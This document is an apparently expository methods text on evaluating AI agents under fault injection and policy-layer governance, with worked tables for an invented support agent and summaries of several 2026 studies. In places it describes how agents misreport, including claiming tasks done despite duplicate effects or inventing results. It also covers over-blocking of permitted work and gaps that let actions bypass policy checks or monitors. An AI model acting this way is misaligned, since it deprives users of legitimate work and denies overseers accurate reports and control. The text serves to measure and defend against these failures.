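Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency and robustness separately from success. They injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults with a fixed probability of 0.2, and most of the 15 models came close to the maximum score for fault robustness.

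The main reason for the difference is probably whether the faults persist when the agent retries. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time, so retrying nearly always works. It is useless against most of MCP-Injector's faults. Kraishan's results, which used the same models, tasks and scoring throughout, also support this explanation. A timeout had no clear effect on how often the agent reached the same state as an undisturbed run, while a missing tool lowered that rate from 63.3% to 39.9%.

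The models also differed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models with a 16,000-token context window on a desktop computer. Stronger models may handle errors better, but the 15 also included older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the 15 scored near the maximum, so the strength of the newest models can't be the whole explanation.

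The scoring also makes a high result more likely. Rabanser and colleagues calculate

fault robustness = min(success under faults / success without faults, 1)

so an agent needs only to keep its own success rate, however low, to score 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% gets the same 0.9 as one that falls from 10% to 9%. The limit of 1 also hides chance variation. If an agent happens to do better with faults than without, readers see a perfect score and lose a useful warning about noise.

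Such a ratio depends heavily on the outcome chosen. For MCP-Injector, the judged scores give 3.23 / 8.08 = 0.40, while the shares of finished runs give 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95. The second ratio isn't comparable with Rabanser and colleagues' results because a finished run may not be successful, but it shows that the same runs can look fragile or almost unaffected. A report should give both success rates along with any ratio. Neither study varied persistence, models and scoring separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

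### What counts as containment

Success under faults doesn't show whether the agent noticed the problem and dealt with it. Paduraru and colleagues therefore define containment as a sequence. If a fault occurs at step *t*, then

detection must come at some step *t*′ between *t* and *t* + *w*

mitigation must come at some step *t*″ between *t*′ and *t*′ + *w*′

The final response must also meet all the contracts that apply to the run. Detection means that the system recognises the fault and records it in the trace. Mitigation can be a retry, a switch to another service, a new plan, a question to the user or a referral to a person. The containment rate is

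faults detected and mitigated in time, with all final contracts met / faults injected

The invented support agent's 200 scheduled faults give these results:

| Invented stage | Faults | Share of scheduled | Share of fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | 200 | 100% | |
| Fired | 170 | 85% | 100% |
| Detected within 3 steps | 136 | 68% | 80% |
| Then mitigated within 3 more steps | 119 | 59.5% | 70% |
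| Final result also sound | 102 | 51% | 60% |

The containment rate is 102 / 170, or 60%. Dividing by the number of scheduled faults instead would give 51%, while dropping the final check would give 70%.

The March 2026 proposal allows two of these figures. Its formula requires the final contracts, but its recommended table requires only detection and mitigation and says the final check "may also be useful". Two teams with the same results could therefore follow the proposal and publish different figures, 60% and 70%. Evaluators should call only the first figure containment and publish all five counts so that readers can calculate the others.

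The Wilson interval for 102 out of 170 is 52% to 67%, and it would be wider if it accounted for similarity between runs of the same task. The 70% figure lies outside this unadjusted interval, so changing the definition alone can shift the result by more than chance would.

Containment also differs from task success. If the shipping service disappears and the agent refers the email to a colleague, it has contained the fault but not completed the task. Suppose 81 of the 102 contained faults ended in a completed task and 21 in a safe stop. An agent that stopped at the first sign of a fault could have a higher containment rate and be much less useful, so the table should also include the success rate under faults.

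The final check covers breaches that the fault did not cause. If 10% of runs without an injected fault break a contract, an agent that handles every fault perfectly may still have a containment rate of only about 90%. Readers can allow for this if the report gives the contract-failure rate in the control arm.

### Faults that never fired

In the invented example, most of the 30 faults that never fired were on misuse tasks, where the agent refused the request before calling a tool. Counting these faults as failures would penalise the agent for refusing quickly, while counting them as contained would credit it for handling faults it never encountered.

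MCP-Injector shows that including runs in which no fault fired can understate the effect of faults. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault mix. In 29 of these, the agent called no tools, and in the other 26, the injector drew an intermittent fault that never fired. Excluding all 55 runs increases the drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%.

The 67% figure is closer to the effect of a fault that fires, but the exclusion makes the comparison less fair. Agents decide whether to call a tool, so the 55 runs are not a random sample. Even with the injector inactive, their scores averaged 7.61, compared with 8.15 for the rest. The 60% figure includes every run the evaluators assigned to each condition, but it depends on how often faults fired. A report should include both figures and explain why some faults did not fire.

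The share of faults that fire can also vary by type. In Kraishan's tests, 99% of timeouts and 97% of wrong values fired, compared with 71% of missing tools and 74% of renamed parameters. The containment rates for missing tools and renamed parameters describe only the runs in which the agent called the affected tool. A governance variant that changes which tools the agent calls can therefore change which faults it is judged on.

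Evaluators sometimes cannot tell whether an injected fault fired. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a program that executes agents' actions. In 500 trials on each of two computers, Xu could not confirm that the injector had lost or delayed a reply as planned. Xu labelled these trials unknown and left them out of the denominators, so unconfirmed faults were not counted as real ones, and ran a separate set of tests with better records.

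A permanent fault may strike many times in one run, which raises another counting problem. If evaluators count every strike, an agent that calls a broken tool 12 times contributes 12 faults, while an agent that gives up after the first error contributes one. In the MCP-Injector study, one of the three scaffolds produced 68% of all strikes. Counting one fault per scheduled disturbance prevents the agents that retry most from dominating the rate.

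### How long the agent has to respond

A longer time limit can only raise the containment rate. The invented traces give the following rates for different values of *w* and *w*′, all out of the 170 faults that fired:

| Steps allowed for detection (*w*) | *w*′ = 1 | *w*′ = 3 | *w*′ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 (40%) | 80 (47%) | 82 (48%) |
| 3 | 85 (50%) | 102 (60%) | 105 (62%) |
| 10 | 90 (53%) | 109 (64%) | 114 (67%) |

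The same agent can score anywhere from 40% to 67%, depending on the step limits for detection and mitigation. Evaluators should choose these limits before they see the results and publish how many steps each detection and mitigation took, so that readers can apply their own limits.

The right limit depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. A three-step delay may be harmless while the agent is looking up parcels, but too long if it can issue a refund in the next step. For such an agent, the evaluators could add a contract that requires detection before any action that relies on the faulty result.

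A step limit doesn't work when a tool hangs, because the agent takes no new steps while it waits for an answer. Evaluators should therefore set a time limit as well.

They also have to decide whether a retry by the scaffold counts. The support agent's scaffold retries a failed call up to twice, possibly before the error reaches the model. Retrying can be a good mitigation, but it should be credited to the scaffold, and the trace should show which part of the system responded.

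#### Whether the response fits the fault

Under the proposal's definition, a retry counts as mitigation even if it has no chance of working. Iannillo and colleagues found no case in one scaffold's reasoning records where the agent correctly distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Evaluators can keep such retries from counting as mitigation by listing the acceptable responses to each fault, such as retrying after a timeout, or stopping safely or switching tools after a permanent error.

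How the scaffold presents an error can change the agent's response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this with 13 open models. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the history and described the error in a note attached to the user's request, those five responded correctly almost every time.

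Removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop when it should. When the note also included an instruction to stop because the error could not be fixed, the model stopped in only 2% of cases, compared with 95% when the error stayed in the tool's reply. Keeping the failed call and putting the note in a new message raised the figure to 100%.

Woo and colleagues then built the new-message version into the program that runs the models. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. In a small test, a coding agent that lacked access to a data service reported the problem in all 12 runs with the change. Without the change, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and invented a result in 33%, while a second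 model did each in 50%.

A report must therefore record error presentation as part of the configuration. If two governance variants word or place their errors differently, that difference may explain a gap in containment that readers would otherwise attribute to the policy.

### Wrong results that look right

Agents notice error messages much more reliably than wrong data. In Kraishan's tests, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded.

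The last figure matters for the detection rate. Some agents would have complained about the wrong value even if it had been right. If false alarms are equally common with and without a fault, the share of wrong values that agents detected because they were wrong is about

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44

or 44%. The adjustment is rough, but it shows why evaluators should measure detection in the control arm too. An agent that questions every result would detect every fault and be tiresome to use.

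Obvious remedies did little to improve fault detection. Kraishan told two models to check briefly after each call whether the result was as expected, and their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Models with a reasoning mode detected faults less often than their counterparts without one, by 9.3 points on average, although they changed their next action more often. This comparison covers only three pairs of models, so the result may not hold for others.

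A language model classified these reactions from the agent's next message. On a sample of 92 runs, it agreed with a person 86% of the time. An agent that noticed a problem but said nothing was counted as not having noticed, so the figures may understate how often agents noticed problems. A report that relies on a similar judge should describe the rule the judge used.

Checks on the final state of a database can miss the damage from wrong values. Kraishan's agents still reached the expected state in 60.4% of runs with a wrong value, close to the 63.3% for undisturbed runs. But an agent that only reads a wrong delivery date passes the error on to the customer without changing the database. The final contracts have to cover what the agent tells people as well as what it changes.

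Messages between agents cause similar trouble when parts are missing. Zhou and colleagues removed required evidence from messages but left the messages readable. Of the failures caused by missing content that had complete records, 76.2% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of a problem. No failure was silent when the evidence message never arrived or missed its deadline.

An agent can't always discover that a value is wrong. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though later tool calls exposed the error in only one. For quiet faults, the trace should show whether any information available to the agent contradicted the false value, and when. If the shipping service gives a believable but wrong date and no other source mentions the parcel, the agent's failure to notice the error is little evidence of poor vigilance, though it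 may be a good reason to add a second source.

### When a retry causes the damage

If an agent sends a payment request and gets no answer, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but pays twice in the second, so counting every retry as mitigation would give agents credit for duplicate payments.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes LIMBO, a benchmark that compares agents' work with a record of what happened in the target system. When requests were retried automatically without the agent's knowledge, the share of runs in which each action took effect exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. When every tool accepted an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, agents used the keys in 98% of runs and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs that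 produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Task success rates can also miss duplicates. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a scaffold that checks whether an action took effect before retrying it. On an invoice-recording task, success was high even without the check, but the check reduced duplicate entries.

A program can avoid duplicating actions after a crash and still be unable to determine whether an action took effect. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of the program that executes actions and kept a separate record of the effects. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of the three simpler versions duplicated an effect 117 times, while the full version never did. When Xu disabled the step that checks the target system after a crash, the program still produced no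 duplicates. But in all 100 crashes that came after an action had taken effect, it could no longer determine whether the action had done so.

Because of its protections, the full version completed actions at about one-seventh the rate of the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when the injector prevented it from saving evidence. The tests used one program and no live model, so they measure the safeguards rather than any agent's judgement.

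For an agent that can change outside systems, the final contracts should include "each approved action takes effect at most once". Evaluators should check this against the target system's records and report confirmed, duplicated and unknown effects separately. An unknown effect should count as contained only if the agent refers it to a person. The support agent cannot send its drafts, so a retry that duplicated one would only clutter a colleague's screen. If the agent could issue refunds, the same retry could cost the retailer money.

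### Results by fault type and the harm that remains

The overall containment rate depends on the mix of faults. The invented agent's 60% combines very different results:

| Invented fault type | Scheduled | Fired | Detected | Then mitigated | Contained | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 50 | 48 | 47 | 43 | 40 | 83% |
| Missing tool | 50 | 36 | 35 | 30 | 22 | 61% |
| Partial reply | 50 | 44 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 61% |
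| Wrong value | 50 | 42 | 20 | 16 | 13 | 31% |
| All types | 200 | 170 | 136 | 119 | 102 | 60% |

If timeouts made up 70% of the faults and the other types 10% each, the same agent would have a containment rate of about 74%. Deployers who know which faults are common in their own systems can calculate a more relevant rate from the table.

Missing tools and partial replies have the same containment rate for different reasons. The agent noticed 35 of the 36 missing tools but often failed to produce a sound result without them, so a backup tool might help. It missed 10 of the 44 partial replies, and a program that checks replies for missing fields could catch many of these. Each type has fewer than 50 fired faults, so small differences between the rates could easily be due to chance.

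An uncontained fault may do no harm. Of the 68 uncontained faults in the invented example, suppose 20 ended in a sound result because the agent responded late or never needed the faulty value. Another 39 led to a wrong or incomplete draft, and 9 led to an out-of-scope effect. In one of these 9, the agent received a partial customer record and opened the file of another customer with a similar name.

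Paduraru and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether, after a fault, the final response breaks a policy-related contract. This distinguishes a poor answer from a harmful one, but it would miss the wrongly opened file if the final draft looked normal. Evaluators should check the whole trace and the affected systems for policy breaches.

Results from runs with injected faults also need a comparison with undisturbed runs. The invented agent caused an out-of-scope effect in 9 of the 170 runs with a fault (5.3%) and in 6 of the 200 undisturbed runs (3%). A gap of this size could be due to chance, so the evaluators can't conclude that faults make the agent more dangerous. They should still describe all nine cases, because the remedy for one may be to remove a single permission that the agent never needed.

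## Reporting what the policy layer allowed, changed and blocked

When the support agent runs with the policy shield, every tool call it proposes must pass a check before it takes effect. Two variants with the same success rate can differ greatly in how often the check changed or blocked a call, so a report should also tabulate how many calls were allowed, changed and blocked.

### From proposal to decision

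In *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a program that runs agents on a user's computer handles each proposed action in this order:

1. It converts the model's output into a standard record with an identifier, a tool name and arguments, and returns an error if the call is malformed.
2. It applies its rules in a fixed order. It denies actions on a list of unsafe operations, then changes to data in read-only mode, then anything the current run forbids. The host application's own rules come next, followed by the defaults for the permission mode. The first matching rule settles the matter.
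3. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation when the tool requires it and otherwise allows the call.
4. It logs the decision as allow, prompt or deny. After a prompt, the user or the host application confirms or cancels the call.
5. It executes the approved calls and logs when each one starts and ends.
6. It gives the model either the result or a message that the call did not go ahead, and the model chooses its next action.

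Blocks often come several in a row because a model that receives a denial may try again. The trace needs a decision event for every attempted call, including those that never ran.

Systems name the outcomes differently. Agentao has no rewrite outcome. The March 2026 proposal has one, for changes such as removing sensitive content or limiting a parameter to a safe range, but no separate outcome for escalation. Paduraru and colleagues would either rewrite a high-impact action as an approval request or block it until somebody approves. One team could therefore count a request as a rewrite while another counts it as a block, so escalation should have its own column. For rewrites, the trace should keep both the original and the rewritten action.

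The log should also give the reason for each decision. In *Metis* (Yu, 2026), a similar program, repeated automatic denials can turn into requests for confirmation. If the user has chosen to bypass most checks and the risk classifier fails, a call that passes the remaining hard checks still goes ahead. If the log left out the reason, that call would look like one the classifier had approved.

### Outcomes by risk and type of task

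Paduraru and colleagues recommend splitting the outcomes by the action's risk and by whether the task is benign or misuse. Evaluators should label the high-impact actions before the runs. The proposal's examples include sending email, making payments and deleting data. The invented support agent can do none of these, so its evaluators count reading a customer's address or payment details, and putting personal data in a draft. The 200 nominal runs with the policy shield give these results:

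| Invented actions | Proposed | Allowed | Rewritten | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign task, low impact | 1,200 | 1,164 (97%) | 24 (2%) | 12 (1%) | 0 |
| Benign task, high impact | 400 | 280 (70%) | 40 (10%) | 60 (15%) | 20 (5%) |
| Misuse task, low impact | 100 | 90 (90%) | 2 (2%) | 8 (8%) | 0 |
| Misuse task, high impact | 100 | 10 (10%) | 5 (5%) | 80 (80%) | 5 (5%) |
| All | 1,800 | 1,544 (86%) | 71 (4%) | 160 (9%) | 25 (1%) |

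The block rate is 9% overall but ranges from 1% to 80%. Another proposed measure is the share of high-impact actions that the layer blocked or sent for approval. Here that share is 33% (165 of 500), with 20% on benign tasks and 85% on misuse tasks. If the test set had a higher proportion of misuse tasks, the overall share would rise even if the agent and the layer stayed the same.

Nobody approved anything in these runs, so the 25 escalated actions never took effect. If a simulated approver had always agreed, more tasks might have succeeded and more harmful actions might have gone through. Evaluators have to report how they answered escalations.

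For misuse tasks, the proposal lists three outcomes: a refusal or safe abort, a harmful completion, and a partial completion whose side effects the policy layer blocked. Grouping partial completions with refusals would wrongly attribute the policy layer's blocking to the agent.

### Counting by action and by run

An agent that repeats a blocked request ten times adds ten blocks to the rate per action but only one run to the rate per run. A report should give both:

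| Invented block rate | Benign tasks | Misuse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed actions | 72 of 1,600 (4.5%) | 88 of 200 (44%) |
| Runs with at least one block | 24 of 150 (16%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) shows how far the two counts can differ. The study ran 12 combinations of model and agent program on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three trials each at three policy levels. At the control level, the agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The "non-root" level removes only the administrator rights. The strictest level, based on NIST security controls, also makes most of the file system read-only and limits the network to a fixed list of 205 domains plus the agent program's own provider. The operating system enforces these limits. The agent isn't told about them and discovers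 them when a download or a file change fails.

At the strictest level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167% across all combinations. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks had become impossible, for instance because the instructions required installing a program in a folder that was now read-only. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% at the control level to 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% at the strictest level. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures were timeouts or wrong solutions.

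A third of the trials at the strictest level (675 of 2,051) recorded at least one denial:

| Type of denial | Trials affected | Denials | Denials per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| File system | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The network limits caused 13 times as many denials as the privilege limits but affected less than twice as many trials, so how restrictive they look depends on which figure is reported. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the network denials were for a destination that the system had already blocked in the same trial. Many of these repeats may not be the model's decisions, because package installers retry failed downloads automatically and the logs do not distinguish those retries from the model's own requests. Counting each blocked destination once per trial would remove most of the repetition, so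 the number of distinct blocked requests is a useful third figure.

The 2,051 trials are those of the 3,204 that have complete traces. A shortened trace can show that a block happened, but it can't rule out blocks in the missing part. Even a complete trace with no blocks is ambiguous, because the agent may have foreseen the restriction and avoided testing it, or may have had no reason to test it.

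### What a block count leaves open

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, but not how much security the restrictions provided. The number of blocks does not measure security, because a shield that blocks 160 harmful actions has the same total as one that blocks 160 legitimate ones.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a gate that blocks a change unless it can find a reliable enough way to undo it. In tests with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, it blocked 1,745 actions, including 910 because it found no way to undo them and 833 because they had effects outside the system. The retail actions it blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may be entitled to request. The researchers write that, without independent labels for harm or authorisation, "the block log cannot establish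 false-veto rates or prevented harm".

Changes in task success also don't show whether a policy layer blocks the right actions. With POLAR, Qwen3-8B's average task reward on the airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while gpt-oss-120B's on the retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that classified no airline action as reversible and therefore blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's airline reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. Each version had its own baseline runs and the intervals overlap, so these results can't distinguish the two. The gain may come from blocking most changes rather than from judging which actions can be undone.

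### False blocks and missed blocks

Judging a policy layer takes two error rates, both based on labels that do not depend on the layer's own decisions:

false-block rate = permitted actions that the layer blocked / permitted actions proposed

missed-block rate = prohibited actions that the layer allowed / prohibited actions proposed

It is easy to lower either the rate of missed adversarial requests or the rate of wrongful refusals by letting the other rise. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a policy gateway at six risk thresholds, using 1,093 adversarial requests and 555 that it should have permitted. The strictest threshold stopped 99.91% of the adversarial requests but also refused 89.91% of the others. The threshold selected in the study stopped 74.57% of the adversarial requests and refused 4.68% of the others.

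When prohibited requests are rare, a gateway that wrongly refuses only 4.68% of permitted requests can still be wrong in most of its blocks. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are prohibited. The gateway would stop about 75 of them and wrongly refuse about 463 of the 9,900 permitted requests, so 86% of its blocks would be mistakes. A test set with a large share of prohibited requests makes the same gateway look far more precise than it would be in ordinary use.

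A gate's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per rule or per action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) checks actions against 23 rules that can lead to a denial and counts a clean action as interrupted if any of them fires. If each rule wrongly fired on 1% of clean actions, independently of the others, the average over the rules would be 1%, but about 21% of clean actions would be interrupted (1 − 0.99²³). The study also counts a failed call to the model provider as a missed hazard.

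Rewrites and escalations fit neither error-rate formula well. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts a request for clarification as a failure to stop the violation, whereas the March 2026 proposal groups approval requests with blocks in its high-impact rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) avoids the problem by separately reporting the 22 commands that its gate blocked outright and the 3 that it held for a person. Evaluators should likewise report rewrites and escalations separately and leave them out of both error rates.

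#### Labelling a sample

The label should depend on the written policy, not on whether the action seems harmful. As Yu notes, a gate can admit a harmful edit that is within its scope, in which case the policy may need changing even though the gate applied it correctly. Two people should label each proposed action separately, seeing the information the agent had at the time but not the shield's decision. They need an "unclear" label for cases the policy does not cover, and the report should include how often they disagreed.

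Evaluators can save the proposed actions and give the same set to every guard under comparison, so that no guard scores better merely because it received easier cases. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) does this with human-reviewed proposals.

Labelling only the blocks would reveal false blocks but no missed ones. The sample has to include allowed actions, with more from the groups where a miss would matter most. For the invented agent, the evaluators label all 160 blocked actions, all 290 high-impact actions that the shield allowed, and a random 200 of the 1,254 low-impact ones. They find 56 permitted actions among the blocks and 16 prohibited ones among the allowed high-impact actions. The low-impact sample contains no prohibited actions. The estimates are

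false-block rate = 56 / (56 + 1,528) = 3.5%

missed-block rate = 16 / (16 + 104) = 13%

The second figure is uncertain. Finding no misses in 200 actions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of 1.9%. That would mean about 24 further misses among the 1,254, and the missed-block rate could then be 28%. Labelling more of the low-impact actions would narrow this range.

The type of task is a poor substitute for labelling each block as correct or false. Of the 56 false blocks, 4 occurred in misuse runs, while 20 of the correct blocks occurred in benign runs, for example when the agent confused two customers with similar names. *AgentPolicyForge* measures over-blocking as the share of benign runs with at least one block, which would be 16% here, but only 18 of the 150 benign runs (12%) contained a false block.

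Evaluators can also build some of the labels into the tasks. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack by a manipulative customer with a similar request that the policy permits. In one attack, the customer asks for a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The matching benign request is for a refund to a gift card already on the account. The benchmark credits refusals in proportion to the agent's success on the matching benign tasks, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero.

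The two defences in that study reduced the rate of failures under attack by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average, and they did not consistently raise this score. The failure rate counts both forbidden calls and runs that miss the safe outcome, so it is not a missed-block rate. Where a permitted alternative exists, the customer eventually asks for it, and an agent that refuses also fails.

Small sets of test cases provide little evidence. Yu tested Metis on five prohibited and five authorised actions, and it decided all ten correctly. But with only five prohibited cases, the 95% interval for the missed-block rate extends to 43%.

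### Permission, effect and evidence

An "allow" in the log does not prove that the action happened. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, distinguish three questions: whether the action was permitted, whether its effect occurred, and whether there is acceptable evidence of it. They used scripted requests, with no language model, to test a program that passes requests to outside services. A separate ledger recorded every effect. When a service carried out a request but its reply got lost, the ledger showed the effect while the program correctly returned "unknown". In another test, they shut the program down partway through a request and restarted it. All 60 attempts eventually returned success, but 25 produced duplicate effects.

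The 16 prohibited actions that the invented shield allowed came from nine runs. In six of these, the agent opened a prohibited record, and the database's access log confirms it. In the other three, the agent tried to change a customer's address, but the read-only database rejected the change. The policy log shows "allow" for all nine runs. Reading "allow" as "permitted by the policy" would lead to a report of no policy breaches, and reading it as "carried out" would lead to a report of nine runs with effects instead of six.

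The policy log can also miss actions that took effect. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a caller with its own credentials for a service can bypass the policy check. Evaluators should therefore look in the affected systems for effects that have no matching decision in the log.

### Recovery or conservative blocking

A shield can also make fault handling look better than it is. The proposal recommends including policy outcomes in the fault-injection table "to distinguish recovery from conservative blocking". Suppose that the evaluators compare a lenient and a strict shield, and that 170 faults fire under each:

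| Invented result | Lenient shield | Strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| Faults contained | 102 (60%) | 102 (60%) |
| Contained, task finished | 85 | 40 |
| Contained, safe stop | 17 | 62 |
| Proposed actions blocked after the fault | 9% | 34% |

The lenient and strict shields have identical containment rates, because a safe stop can count as containment. But the agent finished the task after 50% of the faults with the lenient shield and after 24% with the strict one. The block rates suggest that after a timeout, the strict shield may be blocking the retry that would have solved the problem.

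The fault may have made some tasks infeasible, so the strict shield is not necessarily worse. The evaluators should check how many of the 62 stops were on tasks that the agent could still have finished. They also need to know how much trouble a stop causes. For the support agent, the strict shield sends 45 more emails to a colleague for every 170 faults, which is a nuisance. For an agent that issues refunds, the same caution might be worth the inconvenience.

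### Logging decisions without enforcing them

A variant with no policy layer blocks nothing, so its row in the outcome table would be empty. Evaluators can fill the row by running the policy layer in observe-only mode, where it logs whether it would have allowed, changed or blocked each action but lets every action through.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) compares three modes. The unmonitored mode has no check. In the observe mode, a check logs violations without intervening, and the model's prompt, tool descriptions and tool responses are the same as in the unmonitored mode, so nothing reveals the check. In the enforce mode, the check blocks forbidden calls and returns a denial message. The study scores each attempt before the check acts, so "attempted a forbidden call" has the same definition whether or not the call went through. Its tools are mock versions, which are essential for observe-only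 tests of risky actions because the forbidden actions go ahead.

For the invented agent, the two variants compare as follows:

| Invented result | No governance, observe only | Policy shield |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that the check rewrote, blocked or escalated, or would have | 165 of 1,500 (11%) | 256 of 1,800 (14%) |
| Runs with at least one such action | 78 of 200 (39%) | 74 of 200 (37%) |

The agent is in the same situation under both variants until the check first intervenes, so the share of runs with at least one intervention should differ only by chance, as it does here. A large gap would suggest another difference between the variants, such as a prompt that mentions the policy in only one of them. The rate per action is higher with the shield because of what the agent does after an intervention, including repeated attempts.

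If a check's decision depends only on the proposed call and the recorded state, evaluators can also run it over saved traces. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* uses this method to compare several checks on identical inputs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a similar replay in which a set of monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on one benchmark but also 29.3% of benign runs. Replay thus lets evaluators estimate missed attacks and false alarms before enforcing a check.

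Neither method shows how the agent would have reacted to a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate. With the smaller of two gate models, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger, the numbers were 29 and 22. Saved traces from the runs without the gate could not have revealed any of the attacks that succeeded only with it, because the agent took those paths only after the gate had changed what the agent saw.

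## Drawing robustness curves and reading them

A fault-injection table describes an agent at one level of disturbance. A robustness curve shows how fast task success falls as the disturbances grow. Paduraru and colleagues define it as

R(B) = (1 / NS) × Σ Y(task, seed, δ*(B))

where N is the number of tasks and S the number of seeds. Y is 1 if the run achieves its objective and 0 if it does not. δ*(B) is a set of disturbances whose total cost in the run is at most B, the perturbation budget. R(0) is the nominal success rate.

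Evaluators can choose δ*(B) by drawing disturbances at random or by searching for damaging ones. The curve from random draws shows how the agent copes with a typical disturbance of a given size, and the curve from the search shows how much harm a well-chosen disturbance can do. Both are called R(B), so a report has to label which is which. The proposal recommends plotting both where possible.

### Putting a price on a disturbance

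The proposal calculates the cost of a disturbance at one step as

cost = c_tok × tokens changed + c_hook × fault hooks used + c_mag × η

and adds up the steps. A fault hook is a point where the evaluators can make a service misbehave, for instance by forcing a timeout. η measures how far they alter a response, for instance by removing fields from a customer record. The three c's are weights, and the proposal gives no values for them.

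Changing the weights can alter the curve as much as changing the agent can. Suppose evaluators apply at most one of three disturbances to each run of the invented support agent, which succeeds in 77% of undisturbed runs.

| Invented disturbance | Tokens | Hooks | η | Success | Cost, weights 0.02, 1, 1 | Cost, weights 0.04, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping service times out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 74% | 1 | 1 |
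| Misleading paragraph in the email | 50 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 1 | 2 |
| Half the customer record missing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 55% | 2 | 3 |

If the evaluators always apply the most damaging disturbance the budget allows, success at budgets 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 77%, 65%, 55% and 55% with the first weights, and 77%, 74%, 65% and 55% with the second. The second weights make the agent look more robust, although the runs are the same. Curves from two reports are comparable only if the disturbances and the weights match.

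Token counts are also a crude measure of a disturbance's size. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse a request, while a long email signature adds dozens without changing the request. Evaluators should check that each disturbed task still has the same correct outcome. If they delete the order number, for example, the agent may be right to stop and ask for it.

One way to make the weights meaningful is to base them on frequency, so that a disturbance that affects 1 run in 10 has a weight of 1 and one that affects 1 in 100 has a weight of 2. Two independent 1-in-10 disturbances would then coincide in 1 run in 100, which is consistent with adding their weights. This doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a rare disturbance every time.

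### Drawing the two curves

1. Choose the kinds of disturbance, the weights and the budgets before seeing any results. Include budget 0 and go far enough for success to fall clearly.
2. For the random curve, draw disturbances at each budget and state how. Drawing from everything that costs up to 3 produces many cheap disturbances, so the curve will probably be higher than if every draw costs close to 3.
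3. For the searched curve, look for damaging disturbances separately for each task, with a fixed number of trial runs.
4. Run the chosen disturbances again on fresh seeds, and plot only these new runs.
5. Plot both curves with intervals, for at least two categories of task.

Searching separately for each task matters because different tasks have different weak points. If one disturbance makes an agent fail half of the tasks and another makes it fail the other half, success is 50% under either disturbance alone, but zero when the worst disturbance is chosen for each task. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing image classifiers, likewise recommends finding the strongest attack on each example before averaging.

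Rerunning a disturbance on fresh seeds helps show whether it caused a failure or the agent failed by chance. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and the search tries 20 harmless disturbances once each. The chance that at least one run fails is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so at least one harmless disturbance will almost certainly look damaging. If that disturbance were rerun on fresh seeds, the agent would still succeed 80% of the time.

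The worst-case score in Xu's *AI Agent Systems* counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds under every disturbance tested. If each disturbance gets only one run, the score can be low even when the disturbances are harmless. An agent with a 90% chance of success under each of ten such disturbances would score 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

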